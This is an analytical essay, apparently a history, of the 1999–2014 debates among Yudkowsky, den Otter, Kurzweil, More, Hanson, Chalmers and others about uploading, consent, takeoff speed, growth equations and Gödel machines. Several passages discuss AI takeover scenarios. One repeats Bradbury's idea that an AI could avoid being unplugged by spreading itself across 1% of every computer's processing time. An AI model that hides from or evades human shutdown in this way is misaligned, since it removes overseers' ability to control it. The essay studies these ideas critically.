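Yudkowsky guessed that the best course was to join two adults' brains with grids of electrodes that could both read and write, in the hope that each brain would learn to decode the other. If two people were not enough, he would go on to groups of 64. The plan depended on one neuroscientist's theory of how the cortex represents thoughts. Yudkowsky thought surgery needed years of lead time and had to begin in infancy to be really effective, so he expected it to produce at most a few of the programmers who finished the AI. *Singularity and AIs*, a 2002 post, gave enhanced people a larger part. It began, as Clemmensen did, with people and computers working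 together. The augmented people would then improve themselves and write the AI.

### "Requires a Power to help"

In July 1999 a subscriber who wrote as den Otter proposed a way to become superintelligent without trusting an AI. People should concentrate on uploading, and when it worked, everyone in the project should upload at the same moment so that nobody got a head start. Billy Brown replied that uploading was much harder than its supporters realised. He preferred brain implants, which he expected to bring gains much sooner and to let people move into software gradually.

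Yudkowsky called the plan "bordering on the absurd". If progress continued at its current rate with no singularity, he expected nanotechnology in 2015, smarter-than-human AI in 2020, uploading in 2040 and uploading for the average person in 2060. Someone would have to hold back everything else until then. Den Otter answered that a limited number of people could go first in 2040, and that some of them might choose to raise the rest later. AI would then have to be held back for 20 years instead of 40.

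Keeping uploaded people equal is also harder than uploading them together. Suppose their speeds follow Yudkowsky's old series of ever-quicker doublings, and one person starts a month before another. Their speeds are equal until the first person's first doubling, after two years. When the first person has finished ten doublings, the second has finished only five and thinks 1/32 as fast. If each doubling took more work than the last, the gap might stay small, but a head start would then also be much less dangerous. In March 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that upgrading is "an inherently runaway process, and therefore inherently unsynchronized".

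Yudkowsky made his strongest claim on 28 July 1999, when he told den Otter that "a high-fidelity transition from human to Power requires a Power to help". He considered anyone who uploaded without one a suicide volunteer, because evolution had not designed human minds to tolerate changes to their architecture, and insanity was the likely result. The following March he supported this with the example of anosognosia, a condition in which damage to the right side of the brain can leave people unable to move their left arm and unaware of it. They explain the failure away and get angry with anyone who contradicts them. Similarly, someone who rewrites his own mind might break the part that would have noticed the mistake.

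This is a good argument for having somebody else watch, but it doesn't show that the watcher must be a superintelligence, since ordinary doctors diagnose anosognosia. Den Otter's plan also included watchers. After tests on animals and then on volunteers, who he thought would include many serious gamers, each uploaded person would try changes on a slowed-down copy of himself, then either delete the copy or merge with it. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed. The method could also be slow. If an upgrade takes five years to drive a mind mad, and the copy runs at a tenth of the tester's speed, the tester has to watch for fifty of his own years.

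If every human who becomes a Power needs a Power's help, the first Power can't have been human. That suited Yudkowsky, who wanted an AI to come first, and he suggested that den Otter write one and have it do the upgrading. In the same message, he described another route that he called improbable, in which people with enhanced brains might become just smart enough to work out how to upload themselves. Each person would then need help only from someone slightly ahead, or from their own slightly improved judgement. This depends on there being small steps that are both useful and safe, and neither Yudkowsky nor den Otter could know whether such steps existed.

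They also disagreed about whether a superintelligence would want to help. Den Otter thought it would care about people as much as people care about ants, and doubted that something that could expand its own mind at will could need peers. Yudkowsky replied that the same would be true of uploaded humans. This was a serious problem for den Otter, because his plan made everyone outside the project depend on the charity of the people inside it.

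Yudkowsky then argued that even an extreme pessimist should give AIs a 10% chance of being benevolent, while even an extreme optimist should give den Otter only a 1% chance of being among the first six people to upload. Den Otter said that the group could just as well be 6,000 people, and put the chance of survival at up to 50% for those who took part. No data supported any of these numbers, so the tenfold advantage that Yudkowsky claimed for AI reflects how differently the two of them guessed.

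### What a weaker mind can take in

The gentlest way for a helpful superintelligence to make weaker minds smarter would be to teach them. In June 2002 Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued on SL4 about how much one mind can pass to another by teaching, though they were discussing humans teaching a young AI. Goertzel gave the example of mathematical proof. Books hardly ever state which strategies tend to work in which situations, but everyone who learns advanced mathematics picks this up by reading proofs and asking questions about them. Programmers similarly learn from other people's code, and would learn far more slowly without it. Yudkowsky was not sure that people learn patterns of thought from one another at all. Goertzel seems to be right, since students who have read many proofs do get better at finding new ones.

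On SL4 that October, James Rogers insisted that intelligence can't be learned, because a system must already be intelligent to learn. Bill Hibbard, whom he was criticising, agreed with him about this. The transhumanist *FAQ* makes Vinge's point that speeding up a dog's mind wouldn't give it human insight, and adds that some people think there could be minds no human brain could match at any speed. Yudkowsky had once been more hopeful about people, guessing that a normal human who lived for a few trillion years could work out most of the secrets of the universe. Vinge's point and Yudkowsky's guess could both be right if humans have passed some threshold that dogs haven't, but nobody on the lists had a way to check.

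A better teacher could only partly shorten a wait of a few trillion years, because the pupil still has to learn the material. A superintelligence might write the perfect textbook in a second, but someone who reads 250 words a minute would still need almost seven hours to read 100,000 words, before doing any of the exercises. If the pupil is a program, the teacher can change its code directly, so an AI could probably upgrade other AIs long before it could do much for people. To make a person smarter as quickly, it would have to rewrite or upload their brain. That might remove the limits on both capacity and speed, but the person might not want it and might not survive it as the same person.

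### Consent

In *singularity logic loop*, posted to the Extropians list in April 2002, spike66 (2002) described the hardest takeoff anyone had suggested. In the last few minutes, an AI writes all the software it needs and then uploads every sentient being into a simulation so smoothly that nobody notices. Yudkowsky replied that any superintelligence worthy of the name could do that, but that doing it against people's will would violate Friendliness.

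Corbin (2002), in *Definitions of friendliness? (was singularity loop logic)*, argued that everyone would be better off uploaded, "whether they realize it or not". At the very least, their lives would seem the same as before, but with no risk of ending and probably fewer annoyances such as red lights. Yudkowsky answered that this would be "friendly but not Friendly", and compared it to an AI that keeps 99% of the universe for itself and helps the humans in the remaining 1% whenever they ask. Leitl took the exchange as proof that people had no agreed measure of Friendliness.

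Corbin later asked whether those who disagreed would leave people to die on a raft at sea. The comparison works for people who want to be rescued, but at least one subscriber did not, and wrote of having got out of one womb and not wanting to climb back into another without a lot of thought. Atkins replied that life in a simulation might offer as much freedom as life outside, or more. She may be right, but the subscriber objected to someone else making the choice.

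The same problem had come up in October 2000, in a thread about raising animals to human intelligence. One post argued that animals should be happy to receive our intelligence, since hardly any of us would give it up to go back to being animals. Atkins thought a large part of the ethical question was the original dog's right to be left alone, and asked what could be wrong with changes that someone volunteers for.

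The argument from gratitude relies on the thanks of the upgraded dog, but nobody asked the original dog before the operation. In the March 2000 exchange, Yudkowsky had said that system A turns into system B because A thinks it's a good idea, and that B's opinion doesn't count. He was discussing whether a machine would rebuild itself around pleasure, but the principle also fits this case. A dog can't give that kind of approval, and a person can give it only to the extent that she understands the offer. If she fully understood what it is like to be a superintelligence, she would hardly need the upgrade. Smaller steps would help here too, since she could decide after each one whether to continue.

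### Whether it is still you

Den Otter expected to change dramatically and didn't mind, as long as he stayed conscious and reasonably in control throughout. He argued that a person is in some ways the opposite of what he was at two, five or twelve, and is still himself. Yudkowsky asked whether, if all superintelligences converged on exactly the same state, it would matter if the one you started from had the label "den Otter" or "Bill Gates". Den Otter said it would, because he wanted to experience the ascent personally, and Gates's survival would be no use to him.

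Yudkowsky's own standard, in the March 2000 message, was that some shred of your thoughts, emotions and original motivations has to survive, or you are as dead as if you had shot yourself. This differs from den Otter's test, and a gradual upgrade could pass one and fail the other. Suppose a machine replaces a random 1% of a woman's memories and motives every week. She never loses consciousness, and no single week changes her much. After a year about 59% of the original is left, and after ten years about half of one per cent. By den Otter's test she has survived, provided she stayed in control. By Yudkowsky's she has nearly died.

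Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, distinguishes gradually replacing parts of the brain from uploading it by a scan. A scan that does no damage leaves the original in place, and it is hard to see how the copy's good fortune helps her. Den Otter rejected scanning for this reason, calling it "utterly useless" from the individual's point of view. The plan to delete test copies is consistent with that view, but every copy would remember being den Otter and would presumably object to being deleted on the same grounds.

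In March 1999 Yudkowsky hoped for AIs that would be our good friends and "upgrade us *gently*". A year later he explained why the upgrades should be gentle. A mind that changes gradually builds new structures to replace the ones it loses, he argued, but changing several things at once carries a serious risk of insanity. He based this on how introspection and cognitive science had changed his own personality, which is a single case and didn't involve uploading. If he was right, a superintelligence that could redesign a person in an afternoon might still have to spread the changes over years.

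## 2001 to 2002: how fast the change would come and whether anyone could steer it

Yudkowsky hoped a superintelligence would spread a person's upgrades over years, which would require it to be able to set the pace. In 2001 and 2002, people on the two lists disagreed about whether anything they did would affect the change and about how long it would take, with estimates ranging from a few minutes to a thousand years. Some of the disagreement arose because people used the same word for different events.

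### What would count as a singularity

In July 2001 Yudkowsky said that the singularity happens as soon as any greater-than-human intelligence exists, "big or small". In *Singularity vs. Ronald Mcdonald*, Goertzel (2001) rejected this definition because such a mind might have no far-reaching effect on humanity. His example was Honest Annie, an AI in a story by Stanislaw Lem. He and Yudkowsky could have agreed about everything Honest Annie did and still disagreed about whether the singularity had happened.

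In March 2002 a subscriber to the Extropians list used "singularity" to mean accelerating change, and suggested that technology would keep advancing faster than people could understand it, perhaps until they could no longer adapt. Yudkowsky called this usage a "noncanonical mutant spinoff meme".

Max More tried to separate the meanings of "singularity" in a written dialogue with Ray Kurzweil, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002). One was a horizon that nobody can see past, which he also called a wall. In another, which he associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, human-level AI leads immediately to superintelligent AI, which leaves people behind unless it chooses to upload them. More expected a "surge", in which progress keeps speeding up without becoming infinite and people become posthuman in stages, some sooner than others. He thought very long lives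 would probably come before superintelligence. He expected the change no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, and his best guess was around the middle of the century.

The surge and Moravec's version differ in their predictions, not just in how they use a word. In a surge, people are already changing when the first superintelligence appears, and may be part of it.

### Equations for a surge and for a wall

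Kurzweil replied to More with equations. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, so both quantities rise exponentially and never become infinite. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the growth rate itself keeps rising, which gives a double exponential. (The solution he printed simplifies to an exponential of *t*², which grows more slowly, but his equations do give a double exponential when solved correctly.)

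Moravec had told him in 1999 that the first assumption was too pessimistic, because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. For example, ten inventions that each double a computer's speed together make it 1,024 times as fast. On that view *V* grows like *e*^*W*, and there is a wall, a definite date at which both quantities reach infinity. The two agreed that this was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Moravec then looked for the weakest assumption that still produced a wall. He found that *V* = *W*² was enough and *V* = *W* was not, but had trouble with the cases in between.

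If knowledge, *W*, starts at 1 and grows at the rate *W*^*p*, it becomes infinite in a finite time for any *p* above 1. This takes 1/(*p* − 1) units of time, which is 1 unit when *p* is 2 and 100 units when *p* is 1.01. Kurzweil concluded that a wall and a surge differ by "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions", and assumed that the real curve would stop short of infinity. Past data could hardly show whether *p* is 1 or slightly higher, because by the time knowledge has grown a thousandfold, its proportional growth rate is only 7% higher with *p* at 1.01 than with *p* at 1.

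Two months earlier, Spike Jones, the subscriber who later described the hardest takeoff, had responded to a remark by Yudkowsky about people in denial of the hard-takeoff model. In *how shall the singularity take off?*, Jones (2001) wanted equations for the alternatives, though he didn't write any. He suspected that the right equation might contain a term nobody knew about because it had been zero at every growth rate seen so far. His example was a misguided AI that tries to stop the growth of other AIs, like a human Luddite but with more power to succeed. The result might be a soft takeoff, or several "failed Spikelets" before the Spike, the writer Damien Broderick's name for the singularity.

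Suppose knowledge, *W*, stands at 1 today and grows each year by 5% times (1 − *W*/1000). That factor now reduces growth by a thousandth, too little to notice, but it would halve the growth rate when *W* reached 500 and stop growth at 1,000. Jones was right that a good fit to the past doesn't rule out such a slowdown. But he gave little reason to expect AI Luddites, and an unknown term could just as well speed growth up.

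More expected different parts of technology and society to advance at different rates, "with the slower holding back the faster". He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity clearly rose in the mid-1990s, because they first had to reorganise their work. Programming tools were also improving only slowly. Kurzweil disagreed, arguing that people who still ploughed with oxen had not slowed down Intel.

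That is true because chip makers don't need oxen, but they do need software. Kurzweil himself estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the processing power a dollar buys doubled about every year. Suppose a project needs a year of programming and then a year of computing. Six years later the computing takes less than a week but the programming still takes six months, so the project runs only about four times as fast, even though the computing runs 64 times as fast. After that the project can speed up only as fast as programming does. More's objection therefore seems right, at least until machines do the programming. He could not say how long his brakes would delay the change, and guessed that it might be two years or twenty.

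### The years between 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, conversing so well that a judge could not tell it from a person. He put the singularity at around 2045, so he and More were perhaps only five years apart. He repeated the dates in June, in an online event that SCIFI.COM published as *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (Vinge and Kurzweil, 2002). Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked how superintelligent AI could arrive in 2029 without beginning to "tear the fabric of human understanding" until the 2040s. Kurzweil answered that people would still have to build many more such machines, develop them into true superintelligences and combine them with nanotechnology. Vinge thought the second and third generations of machines might follow the first within weeks.

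The case for a hard takeoff rested on a seed AI that thinks much faster than people and can improve itself without waiting for them. Four days after the chat was posted, Yudkowsky (2002) called Kurzweil's position "absolutely bizarre" in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*. He had once asked Kurzweil why AIs that think a million times as fast as people wouldn't speed up technology. Kurzweil had answered that such AIs were another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil was using "singularity" to mean "the ordinary progress of technology", which produces superhuman minds and then continues much as before.

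Kurzweil's figures support this reading. In the formula he gave More, the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every 14 months in 2002, every ten months in 2029 and every eight months in 2045. Between 2029 and 2045 that computing power grows about two-million-fold, yet the doubling time shortens by only two months, even if machines are doing the research by then. The equations can't produce a jump when machines take over from human designers, because they don't include human designers and treat knowledge as a product of computing power throughout.

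Kurzweil's answer about Moore's law was less strange than Yudkowsky suggested. Hanson had argued in 1998 that design tasks get harder as designers get better, and if they get harder fast enough, superhuman designers might only keep Moore's law on its existing trend. But the difficulty would have to rise by about the right amount at about the right time, and Kurzweil gave no reason to expect that. This part of the disagreement is about returns to improvement, so it would remain even if Kurzweil had given his forecast another name.

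A week later Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about what an AI would learn first. Yudkowsky expected it to understand source code long before human language, because code would be its immediate environment. Goertzel thought that rewriting code intelligently was the harder skill, and noted that most people can't program. They agreed that an AI built Yudkowsky's way would go from human level to far beyond it more quickly. Goertzel was closer to right about the order, since the language models of the 2020s could hold a conversation before they could do much serious programming. They learned both skills from what people had written.

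### How fast machines could rebuild the solar system

In May 2002 Robert Bradbury, another Extropian subscriber, argued that AIs would still need time and energy to lift material out of gravity wells, however smart they were. He expected at least a thousand years of gradual adaptation, so he considered a hard takeoff questionable, "at least in the physical realm". Leitl agreed that physical growth has a maximum rate but pointed out that exponential growth soon becomes very fast. He thought that if machines started on small, scattered bodies with weak gravity, they would not need many years to build enough collectors to dim the Sun.

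Neither of them gave a doubling time, though the difference between their estimates depends mostly on it. A one-tonne factory that copies itself needs about 68 doublings to reach the mass of Mercury. That would take under six years with a doubling every month, or a thousand years with a doubling about every 15 years. Bradbury's point about transport matters more for the later doublings, when the factories have used up the material nearby.

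Leitl also thought that machines could transform the Earth's surface within days. Bradbury objected that atoms can fill a single cubic nanometre in 10¹⁴⁸ patterns, so even an advanced AI could search only a tiny fraction of the designs in that time. Leitl replied that a design can be very useful without being the best, and that the known constraints almost determine the design. Ashby had answered the same kind of objection in a similar way, and Leitl was right that the huge number of patterns proves little. But Leitl also estimated that people would need about a decade of research to make suitable computing material. An AI that did this in days would have to shorten the laboratory work as well as the thinking.

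Bradbury (2002) had one more reason to doubt a sudden takeoff. Signals can't travel faster than light, so he thought a transcendent AI would have to be concentrated in one place. It would then use so much power and give off so much heat that people would notice it and could unplug it. He allowed an exception for an AI that hid by using 1% of the processing time of every computer on the planet. That is a large exception, though sending signals around the world would slow such an AI down.

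These arguments put a limit on what a superintelligence could build in its first week, but not on how smart it could become in that time on existing hardware.

### Whether machines would merge with people

Kurzweil expected people to keep up with machines by merging with them. In *The Singularity*, an interview for the website Edge, he described the next stage of evolution as amplifying "our own intellectual powers" with technology. In April 2002 he debated this with Gregory Stock, who directed a programme on medicine, technology and society at UCLA. According to the Foresight Institute, which hosted the debate, Kurzweil forecast that people would be cyborgs by 2040, with a nonbiological part far more powerful than the biological one. Stock expected genetic engineering to rework human biology while computers grew more intelligent but stayed mostly outside the body, according to KurzweilAI's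 *Kurzweil to debate Stock on 'BioFuture vs. MachineFuture'* (2002).

Reason's *What's the purpose of life?* reported that Stock thought combining biology with machinery was incredibly complex. He said he was not going to have brain surgery to install "the moral equivalent of an electronic toaster". Finney had assumed from the debate's title, "BioFuture or MachineFuture?", that Kurzweil had the stronger side, since machines would advance faster than biology. But Yudkowsky reported that it was Stock who argued that pure AI would have a tremendous advantage. Stock thought machines would pull so far ahead, and brain interfaces and uploading would prove so hard, that people would have only biology left to work with. Kurzweil argued that AI would never pull ahead, because humans and machines would be integrated throughout. Atkins observed that both men took AI's progress for granted and were arguing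 about whether people would "at least get augmentation out of it".

That is a factual question about whether connecting a machine to a brain is much harder than building the machine. But Kurzweil's forecast has a problem even if the connection is easy. He told the audience that the nonbiological part of a person would become a million trillion times more powerful than the biological part. As with Clemmensen's partnership of person and computer, either the combined mind waits for its biological part and a pure AI is faster, or it doesn't wait and is in effect a pure AI that began as a person.

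Kurzweil more or less accepted the second possibility. He said that biology "does become trivial" and that what survives will still express human civilisation. In the dialogue with More, he wanted to call the period after the singularity "post biological" instead of "post human". Testing an implant could not settle whether that result would be good or whether to call it human, because those are questions about values and words.

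After the debate, Leon Fuerth, Vice President Al Gore's former national security adviser, led a session on policy. Kurzweil had said that nobody was protesting against putting computers in people's brains. Fuerth replied that most Americans would not sit still while an elite uploaded itself into a "cyberspace paradise".

### Predicting, waiting and steering

Max More worried that a singularity with a fixed date, brought about by other people's work, would appeal to people as a kind of religious salvation. He called people who saw it this way "Passive Singularitarians". He already knew of supporters of life extension who apparently didn't exercise or eat well because they expected medicine to cure ageing in time. Yudkowsky had suggested that people imagine everything they do has to be finished by 2008 to do any good, and in October 2001 Jones replied by comparing singularitarians to Christians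 who expect the apocalypse. But Yudkowsky meant the exercise to make people hurry, and expecting an early singularity is a reason to wait only if you think your own work makes no difference.

In the June message Yudkowsky accused Kurzweil of encouraging that belief. He thought Kurzweil treated every call to action as a weakness in his argument, because Kurzweil wanted to persuade audiences that the singularity was coming, and saying "do X to improve the odds" admits that things might go wrong without X. Yudkowsky called his own plan for a seed AI an "interventionist timeline". Goertzel, whom he was answering, defended Kurzweil, saying that Kurzweil was working to help people understand the singularity and surely hoped to nudge it in a direction less polluted by fear. Yudkowsky granted that Kurzweil probably did more good than harm, but thought the good was accidental.

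The accusation was partly unfair. Kurzweil had told More that he too disliked passivity, that technology could go badly wrong and that people needed to keep their eye on the "ethical ball". But he had also called stopping technological progress "essentially impossible", and said that two world wars had not disrupted his trends. He seems to have thought that people could influence how well the change went but hardly when it came. In the June chat, Yudkowsky asked what Kurzweil and Vinge would tell the first team to enhance a human or build a self-improving AI. Kurzweil suggested "Respect your elders". Vinge had no surefire safety advice but bet that arms races against the clock were the most likely to end in disaster.

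In March 2002 Leitl wrote that he had nothing against AI itself, which he considered inevitable in the long run. He opposed building a "supercritical AI seed" while people still thought slowly and depended on the ecosystem of one planet. He wanted to make people less vulnerable first, partly by enhancing them, and to prepare for AI that might appear anyway.

His view of takeoff explains the order. He thought the place where the singularity began would be so far ahead that it would completely rule everywhere else, and that people usually lose to something twice as smart as they are. When Corbin asked for AIs with a built-in incentive to be "reasonably nice" to humans, Leitl answered that the constraints had to be watertight, because most of the ways such a system could grow were unfriendly. Yudkowsky also expected a fast and dangerous takeoff, but they differed over whether a team could make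 an AI safe before it took off.

Leitl's plan requires every capable team to wait, but each has a strong reason not to if the first to succeed will rule everyone else. In *Who Owns The Singularity?*, Molloy (2001) expected the very rich to get the first chance to decide how the change would proceed. Enhanced people might not be safer, either. Vinge said in the June chat that humans carry so much baggage that he wasn't sure whom to trust as the first "god like" human.

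Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, from March 2002, describes how a superintelligence could go wrong without anyone wishing harm. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In his example, programmers mistakenly make a subgoal into a superintelligence's highest goal. When told to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. More intelligence would not correct the mistake, because it would only make the machine better at pursuing the goal it has. People would also have no chance to learn from the mistake and try again.

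Bostrom also saw dangers in amplification. If one uploaded person suddenly began improving themselves at an uncontrollable rate, the future might reflect that person's selfish preferences. He put the chance of an existential disaster from any cause, not just AI, at at least 25%, and called this a subjective opinion.

Bostrom doubted that bans on profitable technologies would hold, so he proposed *differential technological development*, which meant trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. He wanted to pursue intelligence augmentation as vigorously as possible, which fits with Leitl's plan. But he also wanted superintelligence early, because people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help with other dangers, such as weapons made with nanotechnology.

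That argument works only if waiting does little to make superintelligence safer. Suppose other disasters have a 0.5% chance of ending civilisation each year, and building a superintelligence now has a 20% chance of doing so. Waiting a year would improve the overall odds of survival if safety work in that year cut the 20% risk to 19%, but would make them slightly worse if it cut the risk only to 19.8%. Bostrom gave no estimate of how much waiting would help.

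People who agreed on the figures could still choose different dates for the transition. Bostrom noted that if a good future must include as many people now alive as possible, a perfectly smooth transition eighty years later could count as an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would have died first. He called that "if" loaded and left the question open.

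## 2003 to 2014: formal models of an intelligence explosion

Nearly all the numbers in the arguments of 2001 and 2002 were guesses. Over the next twelve years, a few computer scientists and philosophers, and one economist, turned the same arguments into papers and books, some with theorems or equations. This work made it much clearer which numbers the arguments depended on, but it didn't supply better estimates of them.

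### A program that must prove each change

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher in Switzerland, proposed the most exact design. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. The program is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver that deals with the outside world and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. It also has a utility function, a formula for how well it can expect to do over the rest of its life. The machine's axioms describe its hardware and starting code and state assumptions about its surroundings. The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now will bring more expected utility than continuing with the old code. When it finds both, the machine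 switches, and the new program may replace everything, including the searcher.

"Carrying on" includes searching for something better, so the machine won't accept a small gain if waiting would bring a larger one. The proof also has to cover any later rewrites that this one leads to. The machine can change its utility function only if the change is an improvement according to the old one, so it can't simply give itself a huge score. As long as the axioms are true, this answers the worry that a seed AI might edit away its own goals.

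Finding the proofs is the hard part. The searcher tries programs that write proofs, and it gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. Suppose the programming language has ten instructions, and the shortest program that writes a useful proof is 20 instructions long. That program gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the search time. If it needs 1,000 steps to write the proof, the whole search takes about 10²³ steps, or some three million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber showed that the search is as fast as possible up to a constant factor, but in this example the constant is 10²⁰. He expected the machine to improve its own searcher, since it might easily prove that doubling the speed of some routine is worth the moment the change takes, but the original searcher still has to find the first such proof.

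Some helpful changes can't be proved helpful, because any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Schmidhuber replied that if there is no proof that a change helps, people can't do much either. This seems wrong, since engineers constantly improve things by trying out changes.

Proofs about the outside world also need premises about it. The machine can use facts about its own code to prove that a faster sorting routine is better, but proving that a new way of learning will recognise more faces requires facts about faces that nobody has written down as axioms. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test because proofs are hard to get for systems that learn from noisy data. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls the proof requirement "impractical" and tests each new version on tasks instead.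 However, a test can pass a change that did well only by chance.

The Gödel machine is a clear case of strong self-improvement, because it changes the code that makes the improvements. But Schmidhuber's theorem guarantees only that each change is for the better, so it would hold even for a machine that only ever made one tiny improvement.

### The bootstrap fallacy

By the mid-2000s, researchers had spent half a century trying to build programs that kept learning, and every program had stalled. Many concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and called the belief that one could the *bootstrap fallacy*. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, agreed that existing machines could not do this, but asked whether that had to be true of all machines.

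Hall compared the question to the universality of computers, which Szegedy had brought up on SL4. Learning might have a similar threshold, which Hall also called universality, and a mind above it could keep improving without limit.

One argument against this is that no known animal has crossed the threshold. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimp-level AI. Another argument is that every learner needs a bias, meaning built-in assumptions about what it is likely to find. Strong assumptions speed up learning but make it useless wherever they are false, so a learner can't be both fast and general.

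On the other side, Hall pointed out that evolution is a blind search and should have stalled at single-celled life, but didn't. Hall found an argument about science most convincing. Individual scientists forget, get old and become set in their ways, but science as a whole keeps getting past the limits of its members, because somebody eventually tries the right bias even if most people have the wrong one. So if engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them, and that community could keep learning without limit.

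This conclusion also gave Hall a reason to expect a slower takeoff. A takeoff would require many machines, each at the level of a research scientist, rather than one machine of average human ability, and people would need years to turn even a complete theory of mind into working software. Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but was wrong about programming, which was one of the first skilled jobs that AI models learned to do well.

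The argument from science supports the claim that learning has no upper limit. It gives weaker support to the claim that learning speeds itself up, because the number of scientists also grew enormously as science advanced.

### One system or a whole economy

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their 1990s dispute in a long series of blog posts, later collected as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Yudkowsky expected what he called "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later retrospective on the debate, quotes his definition of it as a fast, local rise in ability, over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", that leaves one AI far smarter than anything else.

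Hanson also expected fast change. In his model of an economy run by uploaded people, output doubled in anywhere from a month to a year. The main disagreement was over whether the gains would spread across many competitors who trade and copy ideas, or stay in one system that gets far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which improves a set of tools, uses them to improve one another, and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was Engelbart's team, which showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Few inventors have had such a lead in tools that improve tools. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, his team dispersed, and the tools do not seem to have made the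 team radically productive, even at improving tools.

Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He had made a similar point in a 1998 message that Yudkowsky quoted. If half a dozen big insights explained most progress in AI, he argued, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else.

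He also listed reasons why leaders fail to stay ahead. Competitors copy them, firms share standards, and a winner that buys parts from other firms passes some of its gains to those firms. Hanson thought the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely than those from the first life on Earth, mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's loop lacked its most important part, because better tools did not change the brains of the people using them. His best evidence was the difference between people and chimpanzees. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) notes that the two species share about 95% of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago. A fairly small set of changes to the brain had therefore made an enormous difference to what people could do.

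*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) repeats his earlier points that a group of chimpanzees can't replace one human and that an AI could add hardware far faster than evolution enlarged the brain. It adds a scenario in which a successful AI spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made an AI only ten times as fast at carrying out its planned improvements, it would finish fifty years of them in five.

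The best evidence on each side has a gap. The people on Engelbart's team had to read, argue and raise money at human speed, so their failure is weak evidence about a system that does its own research. The chimpanzee comparison, which Yudkowsky himself called only a light suggestion, shows that small changes to a mind can have huge effects. But people overtook chimpanzees collectively, over thousands of generations, by passing on what they learned, which is closer to Hanson's trade in ideas. A commenter on Hanson's later post *Foom Debate, Again* complained that the supply of possible analogies is unlimited and that everyone has a different one.

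Hanson's position has lost some support because he expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded people. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading. But Hanson's argument about leaks does not depend on uploads.

### Chalmers's argument in premises

Chalmers thought the intelligence explosion was an important idea that academics had neglected, perhaps because it sounded so speculative. *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010) restates Good's argument so that opponents have to say which premise they reject. It defines "AI" as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" as one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

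1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, deliberate prevention and a lack of desire to continue. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows a soft takeoff.

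For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the AI. Engineers can usually improve a program or extend a learning process, but simulating a brain more accurately only gives a better copy of the same brain. Chalmers thought that even if the first AI were a brain simulation, it would help people find a method they could extend.

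The third premise rests on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis fills the gap that Good had left. If AI++ means a hundredfold increase in intelligence, and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation reaches AI++. But Chalmers pointed out that a 10% gain might lead to a gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level.

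Chalmers defended the thesis mainly by arguing that small differences in design ability can have large results. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. This is true, but the thesis is about whether a designer's products are better designers in turn, and Turing's computers were not better designers than he was.

He also showed that the argument needs only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and whatever people care about. It doesn't require a single thing called intelligence. If programming ability exploded but had little connection with wisdom, wisdom might not explode.

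Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but thought a lack of motivation was more likely to stop the process. When he discussed this at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the government would not block AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. A journal later published responses to his paper from 27 authors. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of them had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

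### The growth law

The proportionality thesis counts generations but doesn't say how long each one takes. *Why AI may not foom*, a LessWrong post, turns it into a differential equation that gives plain exponential growth. A more general equation, the one that separates Kurzweil's surge from Moravec's wall, covers the other possibilities too:

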